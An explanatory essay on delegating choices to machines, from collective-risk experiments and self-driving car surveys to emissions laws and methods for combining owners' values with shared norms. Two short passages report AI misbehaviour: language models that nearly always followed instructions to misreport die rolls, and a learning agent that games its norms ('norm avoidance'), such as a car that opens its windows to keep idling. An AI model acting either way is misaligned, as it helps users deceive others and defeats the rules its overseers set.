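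Most participants who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customised theirs were more likely to say they would use one again. In mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of the human players thought that people had contributed more than agents, when in fact agents had contributed very slightly more. Gogoll and Müller predict that well-meaning owners will turn selfish once others take advantage of them. Owners may also do so if they wrongly suspect other people's machines of free riding.

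### Agents that miss the target

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger experiment with 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 units, so a fair share was still 20 each, but the chance of losing everything after a failure was 50 percent instead of 90. At that risk, each person keeps an average of 20 of their 40 units whether everyone pays their share or nobody pays, so a group that fails may have chosen to gamble.

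People either played the game themselves or filled in a table that set what their agent would pay. The table had an opening payment, a response to each average amount the others might give, and a second set of responses to use once the fund reached a level the owner had chosen. Some groups could pay 0, 2 or 4 each round, and others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. After the game, the researchers surprised everyone with a second one in the same groups. People with agents could reprogram them for it.

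People with agents paid something in more of the rounds than people playing directly. In the groups limited to paying 0, 2 or 4, they also paid more in total but succeeded no more often. In the groups with five options, people playing directly reached the target 91 percent of the time in both games, while groups with agents reached it only about half the time. Across both sets of options, 59 percent of groups with agents (42 of 71) succeeded in the first game, compared with 84 percent of groups without them (37 of 44).

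Terrucha and colleagues blame imprecision more than selfishness for the groups' failures. In the second game, groups of agents that could pay 0, 2 or 4 collected an average of 79.85 units, almost exactly the target of 80. But a group that collects 78 still fails, and one that collects 96 has paid 16 more than it needed to. People playing directly could look at the fund in round eight and pay what was missing, while the agents had to follow a table written before the game started.

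The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) summarises a theoretical model by some of the same researchers. In the model, it is better to choose a slightly wrong strategy and have an agent carry it out correctly than to make errors during play. The experiment suggests that people playing for themselves also correct mistakes, though this doesn't refute the model.

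Software for real cars could follow more precise rules than the tables in the experiment could express. For example, if the fund held 56 units with three rounds left, a program could divide the 24 units still needed by the twelve remaining payments and pay 2 each time. A fleet of cars with a yearly emissions limit could do the same calculation every night.

How much the imprecision matters also depends on the kind of climate damage the game represents. A near miss is a disaster only if damage jumps at a threshold. If damage grows steadily with each tonne emitted, as Broome's account of expected harm implies, a group that gives 78 does nearly as much good as one that gives 80, and total contributions matter more than the success rate. Agents contributed more than people when the options were 0, 2 and 4, and about the same when there were five options.

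People whose agents had failed in the first game raised their contributions in the second, while groups who had failed playing directly gave very little the next time, although there were only seven such groups. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people with agents may have forgiven low contributors because they could see how everyone's agent was programmed, and most low contributors had not set out to free ride. Neighbours in a courtyard might likewise be more patient with each other's idling cars if they could see how the cars were set.

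### When delegation makes people less honest

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that handing a task to a machine can make people behave considerably more dishonestly. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned as many cents as they reported, so reporting a 6 after rolling a 2 earned them an extra 4 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed the machine.

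| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | People who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| People reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| A machine followed rules stating what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| A machine learned from a set of examples that the person chose | about 50% |
| A machine followed a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a first study with 597 people and in a second with 801, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by saying that most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

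The 15 percent figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People turning it at random would have been scored as honest 14 percent of the time, and some may have picked a middle position as a reasonable compromise. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so the scoring can't explain all of the effect.

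A passenger can turn the Ethical Knob that Contissa and colleagues propose without thinking about pedestrians. A dial from "comfort" to "planet" would let Ben avoid thinking about exhaust in the same way. If the setting instead read "run the engine to cool the parked car", he would at least have to say what he wants.

People can also type instructions to machines in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people do this, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But about half of the human agents refused an instruction to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply, while the language models of the time nearly always obeyed.

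### Why the experiments disagree

Vague instructions explain only part of the difference between the air conditioning and die-rolling results. De Melo's participants made an explicit choice about air conditioning, which resembles writing rules, so they could not easily deny what they had chosen. But explicit rules also reduced honesty in the die-rolling task, from 95 percent to 75 percent, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

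The temptations also differ. Deciding early makes air conditioning less tempting, because people want it most when they are hot, but it doesn't make an extra 4 cents less tempting, because the money is worth the same whenever they decide. Honesty also had little room to improve, because 95 percent of people were already honest when they reported for themselves.

The framing of a task may also affect how people program a machine. The collective-risk dilemma gives a group a target to reach together. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that people who program agents to negotiate or trade tend to make them more selfish, closer to the players of textbook game theory. An owner could see the same thermostat as a way to help the grid or to beat the electricity company, depending on how its menu describes it.

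Terrucha and Köbis have since begun a programme that tests several of these explanations together. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), from RC Trust, the German research centre where they work, describes a design for 3,200 participants who decide for themselves, have to delegate to an agent, or choose whether to delegate. The agents range from simple rules to language models, and the participants play four games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. The prisoner's dilemma is the courtyard example with two players. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone loses out. In the snowdrift game, each player would like the other to do the work, but both suffer if nobody does it.

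Terrucha presented the first results in June 2026. Delegating made people more generous in the dictator game but less cooperative in the other three. Cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas de Melo and colleagues found that it rose in a game with the same basic structure. The results also count against the idea that agents help by removing the fear of betrayal, because delegating helped only in the dictator game, where the dictator has no betrayal to fear. The programme covers both rules and vaguer goals, so comparing them should show whether the interface accounts for the difference from de Melo and colleagues' result.

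The dictator game result may be the most relevant to the climate. When Ben's car burns extra fuel, a farmer abroad bears some of the harm and can do nothing in return. The courtyard is more like the prisoner's dilemma, since the neighbours choose settings too. If the first results hold up, delegation could make people more considerate towards distant strangers and less cooperative with their neighbours. The comparison with the dictator game is loose, because a dictator gives money to one person and sees exactly how much, whereas the harm from Ben's half kilogram is spread over billions of people.

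RC Trust also reports that in all four games people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more. An owner may therefore hand a decision to a considerate machine once and take it back when he notices that he is worse off.

Setting a machine in advance also differs from having one help while a person drives. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people, in pairs, remotely drive small physical cars that could get in each other's way. Automatic braking made them more altruistic, but with automatic steering they stopped taking turns to give way. In a follow-up, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that a more realistic setting encouraged people to return favours, but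 automatic steering had a stronger effect and made them more self-interested. Drivers apparently stopped thinking about each other once they no longer had to coordinate. A car that manages its own emissions might similarly make its owner think about them less, although these experiments did not involve emissions.

### One rule for other people's cars

In the games, people chose the settings for a machine they had been given. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) instead asked Americans which self-driving cars they would buy and what the law should require. Their six online surveys described situations in which the car could not avoid killing somebody.

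In the first survey, 76 percent of people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, an average of 23 percent approved. People were less willing to buy a self-sacrificing car than to approve of it. In one survey, they divided 100 points among several programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. In another survey, people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

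They didn't want the government to require the sacrifice either. Even when it would save ten lives, average support for such a law was below the middle of the scale. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could lead to more deaths if it keeps people in ordinary cars, which are more dangerous. They also warn that these opinions came at the very start of the public debate and might not last.

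People rated the self-sacrificing car at 19 when no law was involved, and others rated the regulated car at 21. The scenarios differed somewhat, but the similar ratings suggest that buyers were put off more by the prospect of their own car killing them than by the government's involvement. If so, a law that made cars idle less or cool their cabins more gently would probably deter far fewer buyers, even if some, like Ben, disliked the warmer cabin.

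Later work also found that buyers favour themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* cites a study by Liu and Liu, whose participants were more inclined to use cars that protect their passengers and would pay more for them. *Willingness to take responsibility* reports surveys in which people learned what their car was about to do and could take the wheel. When the car was going to sacrifice them to save pedestrians, 88.2 percent took over, as did 77.4 percent of those who had intended to make the same sacrifice themselves.

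That last figure suggests that people may not keep the settings they choose in advance. In de Melo's third experiment, people kept cooperating even when they could reprogram the car, but little was at stake. When their own lives were at stake, most people abandoned a choice they had agreed with. The stakes in an uncomfortably hot car fall somewhere between the two, presumably much nearer to those in de Melo's game.

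### From games to owned machines

None of these researchers observed people setting a machine they owned and would keep using. Shirado's participants came closest to real driving, but they controlled the cars remotely and gave them back afterwards. Participants in the other games earned money or points over a few rounds, and survey participants imagined cars they could not yet buy.

Many people rejected the greener settings on Nest's thermostat. This evidence is closer to ordinary life than De Melo's result, and less encouraging. But Nest had chosen the greener temperature, whereas De Melo's result concerns people who choose for themselves. They might accept a cool living room more readily if they had chosen it.

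A maker of cars or thermostats could test this cheaply by asking half of its new customers to choose their heating and cooling settings when they set up the machine, and the other half during the first heatwave or cold spell. If de Melo and colleagues are right, the customers who chose early would pick greener settings. The company would also need to record energy use for a full year and count how often each group overrode its settings, because a green setting saves little energy if people cancel it every hot afternoon.

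## How can one machine combine an owner's values with shared norms?

Choosing a setting early may lead owners to make greener choices, but they still choose alone. If society also has a view on emissions, the car's software needs a rule for combining that view with the owner's. The choice of rule can change how fast the car drives on a given road.

### Six rules for one trip

The 20 km trip is enough to compare the main rules. Suppose the car gives each driving style the score

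minutes + weight × kilograms of CO2

and picks the style with the lowest score. The weight is the number of minutes the car will spend to avoid one kilogram. Let Ben's weight be 1, Anna's 20 and society's 7. These numbers are invented, and they are not a price of carbon. If an hour is worth $20, a weight of 7 amounts to about $2,300 a tonne, more than twelve times the $185 estimate. A weight worked out from that estimate would be about 0.6, which is lower than Ben's own.

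| Weight | Fast | Medium | Slow | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ben) | 23.0 | 25.5 | 30.2 | Fast |
| 4 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.8 | Fast |
| 7 (society) | 41.0 | 40.5 | 43.4 | Medium |
| 13.5 | 60.5 | 56.8 | 57.7 | Medium |
| 20 (Anna) | 80.0 | 73.0 | 72.0 | Slow |

The simplest rule is to treat the shared norm as a hard limit and let the owner's preferences decide among the options it allows. Sifakis calls such limits invariant goals. The machine must respect them at all times, whereas it can complete a transient goal, such as parking, and set it aside. Under a 2.6 kg cap, as under the earlier 2.8 kg cap, Ben's car moves to medium and Anna's stays slow.

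Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to using ethical rules merely as constraints on what a machine learns by watching people. Their point that watching people can't establish what is right also applies to behavior the constraints allow. The objection is strong against a designer who thinks the cap makes Ben's driving ethical, but weaker against one who thinks only that Ben is entitled to choose.

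Under a strict priority ordering, the car satisfies the most important goal first and uses the next one only to break ties. If low emissions come first, both cars drive slowly. No two styles emit the same amount, so Ben's wishes never affect the choice, and his car would take an extra hour to save a gram of emissions. If the owner's time comes first, emissions matter only when two styles are equally quick. A tolerance makes the ordering less extreme, but somebody has to choose its size. If the car treats every style within 0.4 kg of the cleanest as tied with it, medium and slow tie, so Ben gets medium and Anna gets slow.

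Averaging the owner's weight with society's works badly here. The average of Ben's 1 and society's 7 is 4, so his car still drives fast. It would switch to medium only at a weight above 6, so society's number would have to count for more than five-sixths of the average. Anna's average is 13.5, which moves her car from slow to medium. Ben's car emits as much as before and Anna's emits 0.3 kg more, so together they emit more than if society's weight had been ignored. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because Anna could get her slow style back by claiming a weight of 27.

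*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a recommender by Balakrishnan and colleagues that combines users' preferences with norms set by others. It learns one policy from users' ratings and another from examples of acceptable behaviour, such as films that parents would let their children watch. The designer sets a parameter for how much weight each policy gets, from only the ratings to only the examples.

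A minimum weight avoids the problem with averaging. The software raises any weight below 7 to 7 and leaves higher weights unchanged, so Ben's car drives at medium speed and Anna's stays slow. Neither owner gains by lying about their weight. A mandatory weight of 7 also moves Ben's car to medium speed, but it makes Anna's drive faster than she wants.

| Rule | Ben's car | Anna's car | CO2 from both |
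|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner's own weight | Fast | Slow | 5.2 kg |
| Cap of 2.6 kg | Medium | Slow | 4.7 kg |
| Lowest emissions first | Slow | Slow | 4.4 kg |
| Average with society's 7 | Fast | Medium | 5.5 kg |
| Mandatory weight of 7 | Medium | Medium | 5.0 kg |
| Minimum weight of 7 | Medium | Slow | 4.7 kg |

The cap and the minimum weight give the same result on this trip, but not on others. On a 5 km trip, even the fast style emits only 0.75 kg, so the cap has no effect, while the minimum weight still moves Ben to medium. Now suppose that traffic lights make the medium style take 24 minutes on the 20 km trip. Saving half a kilogram then adds 4 minutes, or 8 minutes per kilogram, so a car with a weight of 7 drives fast. The cap would still forbid this. A legislature that wants to be sure of a certain total will prefer the cap, and one that wants to avoid savings that take too much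 time will prefer the minimum weight, if it can agree on the number. The cap is also easier to enforce, since an inspector can compare a trip's emissions with 2.6 kg but would have to examine the software to find the weight.

### Measuring how far an owner is from the norm

A score in minutes and kilograms suits owners who can put a number on their concern, but many people can say which of two options they prefer without being able to say by how much. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, present conditional preference networks, which record such preferences. Each statement in a network compares the possible values of one feature while everything else stays the same, and the preference may depend on other features. Rossi and Mattei give the example of a buyer who prefers a red car if it is a convertible.

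*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable, 2018) uses two of these networks, one for a person's preferences and one for ethical priorities. The team defined a distance between the rankings the two networks produce. Because even a small network can rank a huge number of options, they also developed approximations of this distance that a computer can calculate quickly.

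In an invented example, Ben's car can drive fast or slowly, with the air conditioning on or off. Ben always prefers to drive fast. He wants the air conditioning on when driving fast and off when driving slowly, since he can then open a window. The ethical network ranks slow above fast and off above on. One simple measure of the distance between Ben's network and the ethical one counts the pairs of options that they rank differently.

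| Pair of options | Ben prefers | Ethical network prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, on / fast, off | Fast, on | Fast, off |
| Fast, on / slow, on | Fast, on | Slow, on |
| Fast, on / slow, off | Fast, on | Slow, off |
| Fast, off / slow, off | Fast, off | Slow, off |
| Fast, off / slow, on | Fast, off | No ranking |
| Slow, on / slow, off | Slow, off | Slow, off |

They disagree on four pairs and agree on one. The ethical network can't rank the remaining pair, because each option is better in one respect. If that pair counts as half a disagreement, the distance is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

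According to Rossi and Mattei, the machine follows the owner's preferences as long as the distance stays below a threshold. Otherwise, it goes down the owner's ranking until it reaches a compromise that falls within a second threshold. Ben's first choice is to drive fast with the air conditioning on, followed by fast with it off, then slow with it off. If the second threshold allows an option to differ from the ethical ideal in one feature, his car drives fast with the air conditioning off. If it allows no difference, the car drives slowly with it off.

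Counting pairs ignores how much is at stake in each, so a disagreement over 10 grams of CO2 counts as much as one over 10 kilograms. The first threshold also applies to the owner's preferences as a whole, so an owner who agrees with the ethical network about almost everything could still get what he prefers on the one choice that does most of the damage.

Before a machine can use this method, someone must write the ethical network and set both thresholds. According to its subtitle, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* represents moral judgement based on empirical data, which suggests that surveys could supply the network. In experiments by Loreggia's team, making decisions conform to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce their quality, as measured by the user's own preferences. But how much any particular owner loses must depend on the distance. In the example, Ben loses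 at least his first choice, while Anna would probably lose nothing.

### Letting the stakeholders argue

Representing society with a single weight or a single ethical network treats it as if it had one opinion. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) instead start from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law, which may not share any ethical theory. Their software stores each stakeholder's norms and builds arguments from them, rather than taking a majority vote or automatically putting the law first.

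The method comes from formal argumentation, a branch of logic that studies which arguments to accept when some attack others. Suppose Ben's car is waiting outside a school. The town argues that the engine should be off because children breathe the exhaust. Ben argues that the town's rule has an exception for freezing weather. A third argument, based on the car's thermometer reading of 12°C, is that the exception doesn't apply. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the software accepts it and rejects Ben's. No accepted argument now opposes the town's, so the car switches off the engine. The car can explain the decision to Ben by reading these steps back to him.

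Often two opposing sets of arguments are both defensible. In an example by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The parents want to be alerted but don't want the police called. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report, which it does. One defensible set of arguments favours calling the police and the other opposes it. The software chooses between them by ranking the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top and health at the bottom.

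The machine still needs a way to compare two sets of values, and the researchers consider two standard principles. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if it can match every value in the other with one that ranks at least as high. The set of values in favor of calling the police includes legality, which outranks every value in the opposing set, so it is judged better. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie. Whether the house reports a child to the police can therefore depend on a technical choice that few parents would know about.

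The researchers assume somebody has supplied the ranking. They expect certification authorities to supply it before a product goes on sale, but would let users set the order on devices that aren't critical. By that standard, Ben could probably rank comfort above the climate on his thermostat.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) developed the method further and worked through the case of a smart speaker that overhears a grave threat to society. The speaker's manufacturer is registered in Norway and must obey the law, including the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. The users want privacy, but they also want the speaker to report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. The software looks for a recommendation in up to four stages.

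| Stage | What the software does | Conflicts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works out each stakeholder's position separately | 3 |
| 2 | Puts all their arguments together to see which defeat which | 2 |
| 3 | Combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments | 5 |
| 4 | Ranks the stakeholders for this situation | 0 |

The third stage brings back conflicts that the second stage had resolved. One of the manufacturer's norms is that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and one of the law's is that such a business must comply with the GDPR. Together they produce a new argument against collecting data without permission. In a variant where the law permits the company not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to follow the GDPR, the third stage resolves every conflict. A single norm can therefore determine whether more discussion between stakeholders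 resolves conflicts or brings them back.

At the fourth stage, the software has rules about who outranks whom. The law outranks the manufacturer whenever a device collects data. The law also outranks the users if there is a critical danger, but otherwise the users outrank the law. The speaker reports the threat, complies with the GDPR and gives up protecting the users' privacy. These rules determine the outcome, and Liao and colleagues take them as given. They checked the method with mathematical proofs and the worked example, without building a speaker or asking any users.

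Even if somebody has to rank the stakeholders in advance, Liao, Pardo and colleagues give two reasons not to simply program the answer. In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, they say that a machine's stakeholders can change during its lifetime, and that their method keeps it clear who supported which decision. This is useful for a car that crosses municipal boundaries or gets a new owner.

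The method handles reasons better than amounts. In Ben's car, the argument for saving fuel either defeats the argument for saving time or doesn't. Saving the first half kilogram adds 3 minutes to the trip and saving the next 0.3 kg adds 5, but the software has no natural way to take this difference into account unless somebody writes a norm for it.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that such reasoning often works poorly when an action's consequences are unclear. Alcaraz combines advisors that argue on behalf of stakeholders with a program that learns by trial and error, and tests the combination in simulated taxi worlds. Alcaraz also identifies a new problem, "norm avoidance", in which the learner games the norms. For example, if a car may idle whenever its cabin is below 10 degrees, it might learn to open the windows to cool the cabin and keep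 idling.

### When no option satisfies every norm

On a very cold morning, even the slow style might emit 2.7 kg. Under a cap of 2.6 kg, Ben's car would have no permitted way to make the trip. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) handles such cases by letting a machine temporarily suspend a norm and incur a penalty for doing so.

An engineer writes each norm in temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens, and gives it a weight. At every time step the machine either keeps or suspends each norm. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected value of

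sum over all steps *t* of 0.99^*t* × (total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

The factor of 0.99 makes a breach count slightly less for every step that it lies in the future.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot's norms are weighted 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not injuring people or letting them come to harm. In the simplest of four scenarios, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it sometimes breaks to recharge because it could never clean again with a flat battery.

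In the second scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming a penalty of 200, so it waits. In the third, it finds broken glass. The person has a 1 in 8 chance of walking in during the next step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass despite the damage to itself. A strict priority ordering would give the same answer here, but with these weights the robot would accept a single risk of injury smaller than 1 in 200 to avoid damaging itself.

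In the fourth scenario, the person is on the phone, and the robot can interrupt to warn them about the glass. Interrupting carries an average penalty of about 4. Leaving the glass there forever adds only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, because later penalties are discounted. The total of 104 is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot warns the person and never cleans up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass would add 200, for a total of 204, and the robot would vacuum it up.

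Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. The choice matters even more for CO2, which keeps warming the climate long after the trip. The penalty also depends on how long a machine suspends a norm, regardless of how badly it breaks the norm. A car that slightly exceeds an emissions limit for ten minutes would receive the same penalty as one that exceeds it enormously for just as long, unless the engineer adds norms with higher limits.

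The method assumes that someone has chosen the norms and their weights, and that the machine has accurate probabilities for the results of each action. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. With twenty norms, there are over a million combinations of norms to keep or suspend at every step, so a car following a whole highway code would need shortcuts that the vacuum cleaner did not.

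### Three goals on a motorway

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* that designers anticipate conflicts between values instead of leaving the car to resolve them all on the road. For each kind of situation, the designers specify which goals the car may give up on its own and when it must hand the decision to someone else.

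In one worked environmental example, a car on a motorway in normal traffic may choose between reducing emissions, saving time and keeping the traffic flowing smoothly. None of these goals ranks above the others. The driver has agreed to accept up to 20 percent more travel time. If the car predicts with 85 percent confidence that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70 percent confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

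On the 20 km trip, a tolerance of 20 percent above the fast style's time would give Ben's car up to 24 minutes. It could choose the medium style, which takes 23, but would have to ask him before driving slowly. The limit protects his time, but the example has no similar limit on emissions. Because the goals are unranked, the car could also drive fast every day, and the programmer who wrote its tie-breaking rule would in effect have decided how much the climate counts. Adding a minimum weight of 7 would make the car choose medium.

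Rakow and colleagues also suggest rules about how often a value must prevail. For example, environmental concerns might take priority over efficiency for more than half the distance. Ben could comply by driving 11 km at medium speed and 9 km fast, which would take nearly 22 minutes and emit 2.7 kg. If his car drove those 11 km slowly instead, the trip would take over 24 minutes and emit almost 2.6 kg, which is slower and emits more than driving at medium speed all the way. A rule that counts kilometres can waste time without saving fuel. A car could also comply on the stretches where putting the environment first makes the least difference.

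The researchers leave open how often a car may disregard such a goal before it counts as misaligned. They have not tried their design, which is still conceptual, in a car or a simulator. It also depends on designers first learning what people value. The researchers propose simulating conflicts and discussing them with the people affected. Cyclists, for instance, could watch a simulated car pass too close and say what bothers them. Designers would find it much harder to consult the people Ben's exhaust affects.

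## How do existing laws divide control of cars, chargers and appliances?

Legislators have long divided control over machines that people own, usually without describing it as a question of values. They forbid some settings. For others, they set a default that the owner can change, charge the owner for the harm done, or let an electricity company adjust the machine remotely. How much freedom these laws leave Ben often depends on details, such as whether his override lasts for one trip or permanently.

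### Controls that owners may not remove

Carmakers meet pollution limits for new vehicles by fitting devices such as catalytic converters. The limits would achieve little if buyers could then remove these devices, so the US Clean Air Act, as published by GovInfo, the government's legal archive, forbids anyone, including the owner, to knowingly remove or disable one after the sale. It also bans parts whose main effect is to defeat such a device. An owner may still change other features of the car, such as its colour.

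Some owners have reasons to break this rule. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, tampering can increase an engine's power and improve its mileage, and the EPA found in 2020 that people had removed the controls from some 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in a decade. Better mileage means less CO2 per kilometre, so an owner who thought only of the climate might consider tampering green, even though the neighbours would breathe far more nitrogen oxides. An ethics bot that had learned only that its owner "cares about the environment" would not have enough information to determine which pollutant mattered more, but the ban applies to every owner regardless of their priorities.

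The ban still stands, but the government enforces it less strictly. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop their criminal cases over defeat devices, on the theory that the Act allows only civil ones. Managers of companies that sell the devices now have less reason to fear prison, though the companies still risk large fines. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) points out that civil cases continue and were always the larger part of enforcement. Of the 189 defeat-device cases that the EPA concluded in a four-year campaign from 2020, 172 were civil, and they brought in $55.5 million of the $61 million in penalties.

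Private owners faced little risk of enforcement even before that. According to Mondaq's *Freedom to Fix*, the EPA has had a policy of pursuing companies and repair shops since 2020, and in June 2026 President Trump told the agency to consider giving low priority to people who try in good faith to restore their vehicles to the original configuration. A repair is still lawful if the owner has good reason to think it won't raise emissions. Someone who removes the emissions controls for extra power breaks the law, but probably no one will investigate. Owners therefore have more control over their exhaust in practice than the statute suggests.

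A machine can also enforce a rule on its owner. Modern diesel trucks inject a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. If the fluid runs out, the software cuts the engine's power until the driver refills the tank. Truckers have long complained that a faulty sensor can cripple a truck that is otherwise working properly. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end the power cuts, and in mid-November fleets were still waiting for the final rule (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

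Eight environmental groups oppose the change. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), they estimate that if only 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, heavy vehicles' total nitrogen oxide emissions would rise by as much as 38 percent between 2027 and 2055, and 16,200 to 37,300 people would die early. These are opponents' figures, but they illustrate when a prohibition makes sense. If 2 percent of trucks can add 38 percent to the total, each adds 19 times what an average truck emits, so a default would fail even if 98 percent of owners kept it. Ben's fast driving emits only a fifth more than the medium style, so a few owners like him would barely affect the total.

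US law no longer limits CO2 from vehicles in this way. The February 2026 repeal of the greenhouse gas standards is in force, although health groups, environmental groups and a coalition of states and cities are challenging it in court, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in October a panel of judges refused to suspend the repeal while one group of young plaintiffs pursues its case.

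Fuel economy standards, which limit CO2 indirectly, remain in force but are weaker. Under a rule that took effect on November 30, 2026, regulators expect new vehicles of model year 2031 to average 34.9 miles per gallon, compared with 49.3 under the previous standards, according to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead*. Burning a US gallon of petrol produces about 8.9 kg of CO2, so over 20 km a petrol car would emit about 3.2 kg at the new average and about 2.2 kg at the old one. This difference is slightly larger than the 0.8 kg between Ben's driving and Anna's. Both averages come from official tests, and cars use more fuel on real roads.

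The standards apply to the average of what each company sells, so Ben can still buy the least fuel-efficient model on offer. The company may have little reason to object, since experts quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* describe the new standards as seemingly inconsequential because they carry no penalties.

### Settings that owners can change

Britain lets owners choose when their electric cars charge but requires a default. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. When the owner first uses the charger, it must let them accept those hours, set others or remove them. The owner can change the hours at any time or override them for a single charge. The one exception is for chargers sold with an agreement to let an outside company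 manage the timing.

So the owner is asked about the default, which partly answers Millar's complaint about manufacturers who decide without asking. However, the peak hours are the same every weekday, so avoiding them eases strain on the grid more reliably than it cuts emissions, since electricity may be cleaner on a windy evening than on a still night.

If many owners accept the same default start time, their chargers can all switch on at once. A million 7-kilowatt chargers starting at 10 pm would add 7 gigawatts of demand in an instant. The regulations therefore require each charger to wait a random time of up to 10 minutes, which in this example would spread the increase to about 0.7 gigawatts a minute. Owners can cancel the wait, but the delay still works if a few do, because it only has to stop most chargers from starting together.

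The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2023* (2019) requires washing machines in the European Union to offer a programme called "eco 40-60", which cleans normally soiled cotton. This programme must be the default on machines that select a programme automatically or remember one. On other machines, the owner must be able to pick it directly, without first setting a temperature or a load. Owners can still wash everything at 60 degrees.

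The regulation also reserves the word "eco" for one programme's name and bars manufacturers from calling any programme "normal", "daily", "regular" or "standard". Those words would suggest that a more wasteful programme was the sensible choice. An equivalent rule for cars would bar Tesla from using the name "Standard" for a profile that drove fast enough to get a speeding ticket.

The rules also cover software updates. An update may not increase a machine's declared energy consumption unless the owner explicitly agrees beforehand, and refusing the update must not affect performance. Even with the owner's consent, no update may take the machine below the legal requirements. The owner therefore controls changes above the minimum standard, and the manufacturer cannot undo a green setting without asking. The European Commission expects its new washing machine rules to save up to 5 terawatt-hours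 of electricity a year by 2030, but this estimate covers the rules as a whole and does not separate out the default's contribution.

The EU requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from signs or maps and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to slow the car. The requirement has covered new cars generally since July 2024, when the rules described in Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation* took effect. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the driver must be able to switch the system off, but it comes back on each time the car starts. Switching it back on must not take more steps than switching it off.

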